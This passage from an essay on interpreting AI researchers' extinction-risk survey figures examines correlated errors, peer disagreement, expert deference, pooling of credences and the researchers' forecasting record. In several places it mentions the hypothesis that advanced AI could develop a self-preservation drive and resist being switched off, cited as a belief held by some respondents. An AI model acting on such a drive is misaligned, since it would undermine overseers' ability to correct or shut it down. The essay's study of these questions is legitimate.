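σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the spread of the individual errors and ρ their correlation. With σ = 23, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,321, it comes to 7.3 points. The number of independent people who would give an equally good average is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1,321/133, or about ten.

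| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent people | Uncertainty of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,321 | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 | 93 | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.3 points |
| 0.3 | 3 | 12.6 points |

If researchers' errors are correlated, each person's error has a part shared with everyone else and a part of its own. At a correlation of 0.1, the shared part has a standard deviation of 7.3 points and the individual part 21.8. Averaging over 1,321 people shrinks the individual part to 0.6 points but leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same for everyone. Inviting twice as many researchers would lower the uncertainty in the average only from 7.30 points to 7.29.

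Nobody can read the correlation off the survey. A shared error moves all the answers in the same direction and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the 0.1 is an assumption. (For the same reason, the 23 points that the survey shows are really only the individual part. Allowing for this raises the uncertainty from 7.3 to 7.7.)

The model also assumes that the shared error is as likely to be upward as downward and that it is larger when people disagree more, but either assumption could be wrong. For example, if asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks, it may inflate every answer. If all 1,321 researchers had answered 16%, the spread would have been zero and so would the formula's uncertainty, though all of them could have been wrong. Using the median doesn't remove a shared error, because an error that raises every answer raises the median too.

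### Why the errors are probably linked

AI researchers follow the same news. Those who answered in October 2023 had recently seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI. This news may have improved all their estimates, or it may have led the field as a whole to read too much into a few impressive products.

AI researchers also hear the same arguments. At the Harvard talk and discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both before and after rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. If the case they heard has a flaw, everyone it persuaded now shares that flaw. Among attendees who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. AI researchers may therefore influence each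 other less than the newcomers' answers suggest, but most of them are not experts on this question.

Colleagues can influence each other's estimates. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a further group thought too little was known to give any estimate. Omni doesn't explain how the newspaper picked the fifty, so the answers don't show what Nordic experts in general think. But because the three professors are colleagues, their estimates probably amount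 to fewer than three independent opinions.

The surveys themselves may add to the effect, since a researcher who has no firm opinion but remembers that the typical answer is 5% could easily give the same number.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some respondents disagree because they have different events in mind. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. Their median was 25%, their mean 34%, and their answers ran from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who work on such risks, and the figures cover only those who agreed to publication, so the high median is unsurprising. But the standard deviation was 24 points, about the same as among AI researchers at large, even though nearly all the respondents already took the danger seriously.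 One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be bad.

Others differ over how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. A researcher who accepts both figures and is 90% sure of slow progress would put the overall chance at 2.8%, while one who accepts them and is 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at 9.2%. Their estimates differ by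 a factor of three, though they agree on how dangerous AI would be in each case. But anyone who accepts those two figures would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, whatever they thought about the pace of progress, and at least three quarters of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents were outside that range or at its edge.

People may also make different assumptions about what governments will do. One comment on Hanania's article suggests that some optimists expect a ban or strict regulation to prevent the disaster. If so, their low estimates would not be an argument against regulation.

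Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the beliefs behind the opinions. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements but gave no probabilities. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation more often thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

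The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety theory. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another central idea is scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew that concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

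There is little evidence for that inference. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so worry may lead to knowledge rather than the other way round. Field also had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with the ordinary methods of machine learning, so neither side simply knows more than the other.

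Field's two outlooks give some indication of the reasons behind the answers, which AI Impacts' data lack. They suggest that some of the disagreement is between rival theories of what advanced AI will be like, and in that case the mean is the right way to combine the answers. But the correlations between the beliefs were modest, and many people held a mixture of the two outlooks. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second. This evidence justifies moving only a little weight from the median to the mean.

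### Whether argument brings the answers together

If researchers disagree because each has seen only some of the evidence, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions, then discussed and revised them in groups of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

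At the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the medians for extinction were 3% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially moved the other. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

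Two people who start from the same assumptions and trust each other to reason well should converge once they have compared their figures and reasons. Karger and colleagues therefore find the lack of convergence puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where no outcome would embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

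Another possible explanation for the failure to converge is that the debate was not very good. In comments on the institute's announcement, former participants say that replies in the written debate could take more than a week and that teams had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous. Several wished for smaller groups or calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn. The failure to converge after four months of paid debate is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it first appears.

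Tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some of this correlation may be reasonable, because AI could make the other dangers worse. But the pattern suggests that an estimate of AI risk partly reflects how dangerous a person thinks the world is in general, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

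The reader also can't choose between the groups by their record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them.

### Is there any expertise to defer to?

Hanania, writing in September 2026, thinks the data show that the field "can't agree on anything". He discusses an article by the economist Scott Sumner about judging the risk as an outsider. The article includes a chart of expert estimates from 2022, which range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. When specialists know a subject, their knowledge brings their answers closer together, and that doesn't seem to have happened here.

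A wide spread of answers does not by itself prove that their average is unreliable. If the errors were independent, the average of 1,321 poor guesses would be excellent, and Grace and colleagues mention that averages of many noisy predictions can be quite accurate. A logarithmic scale may also exaggerate the disagreement, because it gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the step from 10% to 100%, and a respondent may not care much about the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Researchers also largely agree about some things, such as giving safety research a higher priority.

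Better evidence for Hanania's view is that thinking harder about the question does not seem to make people's answers converge. The safety leaders have presumably thought about it more than almost anyone, yet their answers were as scattered as those of ordinary AI researchers. The tournament's participants argued for months and kept their original views. So insiders probably have no special knowledge that yields a number.

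How a reader should respond to this is less clear. If the researchers' figure is only as informative as ten independent guesses, it is a poor estimate, but her own guess counts as one at most. Hanania's argument would justify trusting the survey less than a weather forecast, but not replacing its figure with her own first impression, still less with zero.

### What the spread implies about confident answers

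Grace and colleagues argue instead that the spread shows there isn't strong evidence, understood by all experts, that an extinction-level outcome is either certain or implausible. If someone had found a convincing proof that advanced AI must be harmless, the people who build AI would probably know of it, and their answers would cluster near zero. So anyone who puts the risk at one in a million, or at 99%, must believe they have seen something that most specialists have missed or failed to understand.

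This argument is sound, but its strength depends on how closely the specialists have studied the question. A thousand dentists asked about an obscure point of maritime law would give scattered answers too, even if any maritime lawyer could settle it in a minute. Field found that most respondents did not know central concepts of AI safety, and few of AI Impacts' respondents took a particular interest in the subject. So there could be a decisive argument that most of them have never encountered. The safety leaders and the tournament's participants are less likely to have all missed it, and neither group was close to unanimous.

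Grace's point is also compatible with a wide range of credences. It counts against 0.0001% or 99%, but not against 1% or 25%.

### Using a range instead of a number

A reader might decide that no single figure can represent answers this varied, and that her own credence should be a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. She holds a set of probabilities, say everything from 1% to 25%, the quartiles of the 2024 survey, and does not regard any of them as more accurate than the others. This lets her distinguish between cases that she would otherwise give the same number. She may think a 10% chance of drawing a red ball from an urn she filled herself is quite different from a 10% chance of catastrophe that she got by averaging strangers' guesses.

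A range is enough for some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 50 cents and prevents a loss of $100. It is worth buying whether the probability of the loss is 1% or 25%, so the reader can buy it without settling on a figure. If it costs $5, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%, and she needs a further rule to decide. If she acts on the worst case, she behaves as though her credence were 25%, which is a single figure again. If she acts only when every probability in the range favours acting, she will often do nothing.

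That cautious rule can also make her pass up a sure profit. Ignoring the difficulty of collecting on a bet about extinction, suppose someone offers her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. At 1% the ticket is worth only $1, so she refuses. Then he offers her a ticket for $85 that pays $100 if the catastrophe does not happen. At 25% it is worth only $75, so she refuses again. The two together would have cost $95 and paid $100 whatever happened. Nobody with a single credence would turn down both, because refusing the first makes sense only below 10% and refusing the second only above 15%. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she could remember the first offer when she considers the second, and take both. That works, but she then has to evaluate her decisions in bundles, and in real life nobody tells her which ones belong together.

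New evidence may not narrow the range. Suppose a reader takes the quartiles of the researchers' answers, 1% and 25%, as the ends of her range, and then learns of an experimental result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by four raises 1% to 3.9% and 25% to 57.1%. The range widens from 24 points to 53, and the odds at the top are still 33 times the odds at the bottom. She also had to choose the ends herself. The quartiles leave out half of the researchers, but a range that included all of them would run from 0% to 100% and could not guide any decision.

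A single credence can convey most of what a range would if the reader is ready to change it. A surgeon who has seen complications in 5% of several thousand operations will hardly adjust that figure after one more. But a reader who takes 10% from a survey that may be as informative as ten independent opinions should expect a good argument or a surprising experiment to change her credence a lot. She might think it two thirds likely that in a few years she will be at 5% and one third likely that she will be at 20%. Her credence now should be the weighted average of those figures, which is 10%.

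## From the group's figure to one's own credence

Suppose the reader has settled on 5% as the researchers' figure. Mixing the median with the mean would give a higher number, but 5% is the familiar one, and the method is the same for any figure. Her own credence may be 0.1% if she has read the arguments about AI and found them far-fetched, or 50% if they convinced her. She has to decide how far to move from her number towards theirs.

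### The case for moving most of the way

Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person should move nearly all the way to the group's figure. In his view, her own conviction should count no more than the opinion of one equally capable person, and less when the others are experts.

He starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They tell each other everything they have noticed about one tree, after which Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only that the two are equally reliable, and nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Adam and Beatrice know they are equally reliable too, so they should also say 60%. Adam may not understand why the shape of the leaves doesn't persuade Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled that it persuades him.

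This seems to throw away what Adam knows about leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already summarises that knowledge. If Adam moved to 60% and then went up a little because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups, since the average of many imperfect judgments is usually closer to the truth than a typical individual judgment. It also applies to people who know more than you, whose judgment can be so much more accurate that yours adds nothing to it.

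Philosophers had argued for years before this about two equals who disagree. In an example David Christensen published in 2007, friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another gets $45. If the two have been right equally often in the past, it would be odd for the first to stay confident of $43. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) starts from this example.

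Elga (2007) explains in *Reflection and Disagreement* what would be wrong with staying confident. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won, and one of them could reasonably remain 70% sure that she was right. The disagreement would then give her some evidence that she is the better judge. After enough such disagreements, she could conclude that she is far better, even if nobody had ever checked a result.

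The step from equals to experts is the weakest when the subject is extinction. AI researchers know more than the reader about how AI systems work, but the outcome also depends on what companies, governments and armies do with them. In Lewis's parallel from medicine, public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. AI researchers may similarly know a great deal about AI but much less about the risk of extinction.

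Flaws in the experts' judgment don't entitle the reader to go back to her own number. They are a reason to trust her judgment over theirs only if she doesn't share them, and most people who criticise experts never show that they don't. For example, many of the researchers have thought little about extinction, but the reader may not have thought about it much either.

Lewis's own rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. AI researchers don't agree, so a follower of Lewis would tentatively hold a figure near the group's 5% and be especially suspicious of a confident 0.1% or 50%.

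### Whether the arguments still count

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour his own. But he thinks judgments about evidence sometimes differ from thermometer readings. On his Total Evidence View, what a person should believe after a disagreement depends on the original evidence as well as on the other person's opinion. Suppose the evidence about AI supports a very low probability of extinction and the researchers have misread it. If only opinions count, the sceptic must move from 0.1% towards 5% just as far as if she had been the one who misread it.

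Kelly seems right that something is missing there. But misreading the evidence feels the same as reading it correctly, so although his view may be a good account of who is justified, it does little to help the sceptic find out whether she is. She could check a restaurant bill with a calculator, but on extinction she has only the arguments that she and the researchers already judge differently.

He also describes two people with the same evidence, one of whom is 70% sure of something and the other slightly less. Each thinks the other's credence is perfectly reasonable, so it is hard to see why either should move. A defender of equal weight who says they must has to claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. That is hard to believe about AI, where the evidence is so indirect that 3% and 8% seem equally defensible. A reader at 3% can therefore reasonably stay there. But 0.1%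 and 5% can hardly both be reasonable responses to the same evidence, since their odds differ by a factor of 53.

Other critics object that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. Someone who considered only her belief that she is awake would have to put the chance that she is awake at about 67%, which is absurd, because she has much better evidence than that. In the same way, a reader who has studied AI for years and tracked the accuracy of her own forecasts shouldn't treat herself as just another person who trusts her own reasoning.

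This objection works against a crude modesty that gives everyone's opinion equal weight, but Lewis allows weights to vary with ability. People still disagree about how readily someone may give their own opinion a high weight. A sensible standard is to require evidence of ability that a stranger could check, such as a record of accurate forecasts. Feeling that one has understood the problem better than the researchers would not meet that standard.

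Critics also point out that modest people have to choose whom to defer to. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10%, although most people in the world believe in God. He discounts the majority because people don't arrive at the belief independently, and he gives more weight to the well informed, who tend to be atheists. These decisions are reasonable, but he had to use his own judgment to make them. He concedes that choosing the experts can come to resemble arguing about the question itself. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would have doubted that anyone could soon make a vastly more powerful bomb, but the physicists building one would not have.

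With AI, the choice of experts changes the answer a lot. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who estimated extinction alone by 2100, gave 0.38%, while the AI researchers who had thought most about the subject gave 9%. Even a reader who sincerely defers to one of these groups is relying on her own judgment about who would know.

### Whether modesty defeats itself

Weatherson observes that the principle that equally able people should split the difference when they disagree is itself a philosophical position, and equally able philosophers disagree about it. Lewis reports that only a minority of epistemologists accept anything like his version. Someone who applied the principle to this disagreement would apparently have to give it up.

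*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) gives the example of Connie, who is 99% sure that people should conciliate, meaning move towards the opinions of their equals. Steadman, whom she considers her equal, is just as sure that they should stand firm. She applies conciliation to their disagreement and drops to about 50%. But now she thinks it about as likely as not that she should have stood firm at 99%, so she averages the two recommendations and rises to about 75%. That makes her trust conciliation more, so she falls again to about 62%, and so on.

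The sequence does settle. If Connie started with complete confidence and c is where she ends up, then

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1,

which gives c = 2/3. Christensen finds even this stable point strange, because the more she trusts conciliation, the lower the credence in conciliation that it recommends to her.

He also discusses a deeper problem from Elga's *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010). A method that sometimes tells people to follow a different method gives contradictory advice, as a consumer magazine would if it recommended one toaster and also recommended trusting a rival magazine that prefers another. Elga concludes that people should move toward others' views on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Lewis makes a similar exception and admits that it is inelegant.

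The exception is less arbitrary than it looks, since any method needs something to stop it from recommending its own replacement. But suppose the reader rejects it and, like Connie, ends up with a credence of two thirds in modesty and one third in standing firm. Modesty would put the reader at 5%. If standing firm would mean 0.1%, the weighted average is 3.4%. If it would mean 50%, the average is 20%. Doubts about modesty therefore lower the sceptic's figure by less than two percentage points, but raise the worried reader's by 15.

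### What full deference would require

In its strictest form, deference is a condition on the reader's probabilities before she learns what the expert thinks. If C is her credence, she fully defers to an expert about a claim when

C(claim | expert's credence is x) = x

for every value of x. Supposing that the expert is at 5%, she is at 5%. Supposing that the expert is at 80%, she is at 80%. Elga defers in this way to his weather forecaster. He points out that it takes two kinds of trust, in the forecaster's information and in her judgment of it.

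He also thinks that hardly anyone deserves full deference. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Readers can test their deference to the survey in the same way, by asking whether they would have adopted a credence of 95% if the median had been 95%. Most people would have suspected a fault in the survey instead, so they were never fully deferring to it, even if 5% seems reasonable to them.

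The survey's medians are also not consistent with each other, as an expert's probabilities must be. A reader who fully deferred to both the general and the loss-of-control medians from 2023 would believe that one way for the outcome to happen was twice as likely as the outcome itself.

Full deference also requires that, before the reader sees the survey, her credence equal the average of the figures she thinks it might report, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who was at 0.1%, and who knew roughly what researchers tend to say, was not deferring to them then. If she now jumps to 5%, she should be able to say what changed. She may have only just decided to trust them, which is a legitimate reason, but it is a change of method rather than a response to news about AI.

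When the reader knows something that the expert doesn't, Elga proposes a different rule. Suppose he has secretly been seeding the clouds and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts rain at 5%. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. He calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru:

C(claim | adviser's probabilities are P) = P(claim | X),

where X is the extra information. This matters for a survey from 2023 or 2024, since the reader knows what has happened since.

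### The answers as evidence

A reader who doesn't fully trust the researchers can treat their answers like any other evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. They come to agree because each treats the other's opinion as a clue to what the other has seen, not because either aims for the middle.

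The reader would ask how much more likely a survey median of 5% is if an extinction-level outcome is coming than if it isn't, and multiply her odds by that ratio. If the sceptic thinks the ratio is 3, she goes from 0.1% to 0.3%. To reach 5%, she would have to think it is 53. A median is unlikely to be such strong evidence when many respondents chose their answers in the last minutes of a questionnaire.

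Nobody can look up the right ratio, because researchers have no track record of predicting catastrophes. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) offers a simple rule for people who can't work out the ratio, which is to multiply their own odds by the other person's. If two doctors examine a patient separately and each is 70% sure of a diagnosis, the rule takes them both to 84%, while an average would leave them at 70%. The increase is sensible because each doctor has learned that a separate examination pointed the same way.

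If a sceptic with a credence of 0.1% hears an estimate of 5%, the same rule, applied unchanged to extinction, lowers the sceptic's credence to about 1 in 19,000, because it treats every credence below 50% as evidence against the claim. Like multiplicative pooling, the rule needs a correction for the credence everyone started with. If that was 1%, the sceptic's new credence is 0.5%, but the researchers' starting point is unknown.

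Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, keep the idea of deference but relax the equation. In its simplest form, their condition is

C(claim | expert's credence is at least x) ≥ x.

If the reader learns that the expert's credence is at least 5%, hers only has to be at least 5% too, and needn't match it exactly. Applying the same condition to the claim's being false gives her an upper limit. Someone who trusts an expert in the full sense, which covers every quantity and not only one claim, would be willing to let the expert make decisions for her. The reader can therefore ask whether she would rather have the typical respondent decide for her about a costly precaution against AI, using only what that respondent knows. Many people would let the respondent choose a programming language for them but would hesitate to hand over this decision.

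### Weighting the two numbers

Between ignoring the researchers and copying them lies a weighted compromise. If g is the group's figure, p the reader's private credence and w the weight she gives the group, the compromise in log odds is

L = w × ln[g/(1 − g)] + (1 − w) × ln[p/(1 − p)],

and her new credence is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

The sceptic starts at 0.1% and gives the group's figure of 5% nine tenths of the weight. The log odds are −2.94 for 5% and −6.91 for 0.1%, so the weighted average is −3.34, which corresponds to 3.4%. The worried reader starts at 50%, where the log odds are zero, and the same weights give −2.65, or 6.6%. The two readers' odds differed by a factor of about 1,000 before they consulted the survey and differ by a factor of two afterwards.

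| Weight of the group's 5% | Private credence 0.1% | Private credence 1% | Private credence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18.7% |
| 75% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

If the group's figure and the reader's own are both noisy measurements of the probability that the evidence supports, the most accurate compromise weights each by the inverse of its squared error. Giving the group's figure 90% of the weight is right if the reader's typical error in log odds is three times the group's, for example if the group's odds are typically wrong by a factor of two and hers by a factor of eight. Giving it 75% is right if her error is about 1.7 times as large, and equal weights are right if she is as accurate as the whole survey.

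Counting independent opinions gives similar weights. Because researchers' errors are probably linked, the survey may be worth only about ten independent opinions. If the reader counts herself as an eleventh, the group gets ten elevenths of the weight, or 91%. If the survey is worth only three, the group gets 75%. Both calculations assume that she is as reliable as any one researcher and that her errors are independent of theirs. If she has learned about AI from the same articles and public debates, she deserves less than an equal share.

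Averaging the probabilities directly gives different results from averaging their log odds, especially when the probabilities are low. At equal weights, the sceptic's 0.1% and the group's 5% average to 2.6% directly and 0.7% in log odds. Jehle and Fitelson find that several obvious ways of turning "equal weight" into a formula are untenable, so the phrase alone does not determine which formula to use. As with the researchers' own answers, the choice depends on whether the numbers differ because of rival theories or random error.

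Under the log-odds rule, a sceptic can also lower the result a lot by exaggerating her doubt. If she had written 0.01% instead of 0.1%, her result at equal weights would fall from 0.7% to 0.2%, while the direct average would hardly change. With 90% of the weight on the group's figure, it would fall only from 3.4% to 2.7%. Before using the rule with a large weight on her own figure, she should be sure that she means 0.01%.

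### How good the researchers' forecasts have been

The respondents have no track record in forecasting extinction, but they have made many forecasts with dates, and some of these can now be checked against what happened.

In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecast for AI writing a high-school essay that would earn a good grade was 2026. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on an American high-school history exam that includes essays. The forecast for AI driving trucks was 2027, which may turn out too early, since driverless trucks were still rare in 2026.

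The 2023 forecasts for mathematics look much too slow. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave even odds of AI proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and of it solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), many with proofs that a computer can check. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. OpenAI warns that the results without computer-checked proofs may contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to review them. But if even a few are correct and good enough for a leading journal, AI reached the first milestone about nineteen years before the forecast date.

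The forecast for machine-learning research is harder to judge. The 2023 respondents gave even odds of AI researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, by 2042. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI had perhaps not reached the milestone by mid-2026, but it looked likely to do so well before 2042.

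One forecast is still open, the 2023 respondents' estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, we will learn almost nothing about their forecasting skill, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

The researchers were also slow to correct their forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones. The expected dates had moved later for 15 of them, after years of rapid progress. This may be partly because the questionnaire asked how many years remained, so even a task that AI had already mastered received a date in the future.

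Averaging about 250 estimates per task did not remove these errors. The mathematics forecasts were too slow because most respondents leaned the same way. We also can't assume that the reader would have done better. Very few people in 2023 expected AI to produce publishable theorems within three years, and a reader who says she did would need to show that she held that view at the time.

Skill at forecasting dates probably transfers only weakly to forecasting extinction. Forecasting when AI will prove theorems requires knowing what AI can do and how fast it is improving, which is researchers' daily work. Forecasting extinction also requires knowing whether anyone will lose control of AI and whether institutions would react in time. If researchers misjudged the subject they know best, there is little reason to expect precision on extinction. But forecasters who are bad at dates could still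 be right that a danger is neither negligible nor likely.

The direction of the error may transfer better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. If researchers in 2023 underestimated the speed of progress, and would agree with the panel that faster progress raises the risk, their extinction figures were somewhat too low.

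AI Impacts claims less for the forecasts than a reader inclined to defer to experts might. Grace writes there that respondents differ so much that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate. She still thinks the answers are worth listening to, for two reasons. First, they refuted many people's assumption that nobody in AI was worried. Second, any policy on AI already depends on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

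Given this record, a weight of 99% for the group would be too high, because the respondents have collectively been wrong by many years about matters close to their work. Equal weights would make sense only if the reader thought her own judgment was as good as the whole survey's, and very few people have grounds to think that. For a reader with no forecasting record, giving the group between 75% and 90% of the weight seems fair. That puts the sceptic between 1.9% and 3.4%, and the worried reader between 6.6% and 9.9%. A superforecaster who had studied AI could reasonably give herself more weight.

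### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median answer to the long-run impact question stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, even though the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If HLMI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives, the median should have risen.

The question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point, so a respondent who now expects it in 2047 rather than 2060 has no reason to change her answer if she thinks it would be equally dangerous in either year. She could also have come to think HLMI both nearer and better controlled, since the year before the 2023 survey brought ChatGPT but also public warnings and the first serious efforts at regulation.

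A real change could also have been too small to show in the median. The same panel's estimates for 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A researcher who accepted both and raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% would raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 5.2%, but would report 5% both times if they answered in multiples of five.

Other speculative questions in the survey produced equally steady medians. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The medians were 20% and 80% in all three surveys. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the two-year median was 10% each time, while the thirty-year median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60%. The surveys went to different people each time, and it would be surprising if careful calculations by different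 people in 2016 and 2023 kept arriving at the same round numbers. Respondents probably choose familiar figures when a question is remote from their work, though the steady medians could also reflect settled opinions.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and they also gave higher extinction estimates. This is a slight hint that the two answers are connected, but it is weak evidence because the groups differ in many other ways, including education and culture. An easy way to get better evidence would be to check whether the individuals who gave the earliest dates also gave the highest extinction estimates.

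Three equal medians are therefore poor evidence that 5% is accurate, because a measure can be consistently wrong. Opinion also changed more than the median did, since the mean fell sharply between 2022 and 2023. The reported rise in the median to 10% in December 2024 deserves the same caution, because the median moved from one round number to another while the mean rose by less than two points.

For a reader who gives the group 90% of the weight, the choice between the two medians matters as much as her own opinion. With a group figure of 10% instead of 5%, the sceptic ends up at 6.5% rather than 3.4%, and the worried reader at 12.2% rather than 6.6%. The later survey isn't a second, independent body of experts, because the same kind of people answered the same questions, but its respondents had seen fourteen more months of AI. A figure between the two medians, such as 7% or 8%, takes the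 later survey into account without treating a move from one round number to another as a real change of opinion.

### Counting the same argument twice

After adjusting her credence, the reader will keep hearing arguments about AI. Whether she should adjust it again in response to one depends on who has already heard that argument.

Suppose the sceptic has moved to 3.4% and then reads an argument that she thinks should triple the odds of catastrophe. If she applies it to her new credence, she goes to 9.6%. But if the argument was in circulation in 2023, the researchers' 5% already reflects whatever they made of it. Only her private opinion should change, from 0.1% to 0.3%. That opinion has a weight of 10%, so the compromise rises only to 3.8%. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, shows that Elga's framework has the same kind of problem, since the result depends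 on whether one weighs in other people's opinions before or after learning something new.

Arguments against catastrophe need the same care. A reader who defers to 5% and then lowers it because AI systems still make silly mistakes is adjusting for evidence that every respondent had already seen in their own work.

Arguments that were public but not widely known are harder to handle. Most of the respondents in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so the group's figure can't fully reflect it. Lewis suggests that someone with a neglected argument should estimate what the experts would think after hearing it, then discount that estimate, because people overrate their own discoveries. In the survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave 9% and those who had thought little gave 5%, which is a rough guide to how much knowing the arguments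 matters. Even if that knowledge explained the whole gap, it would not quite double the odds.

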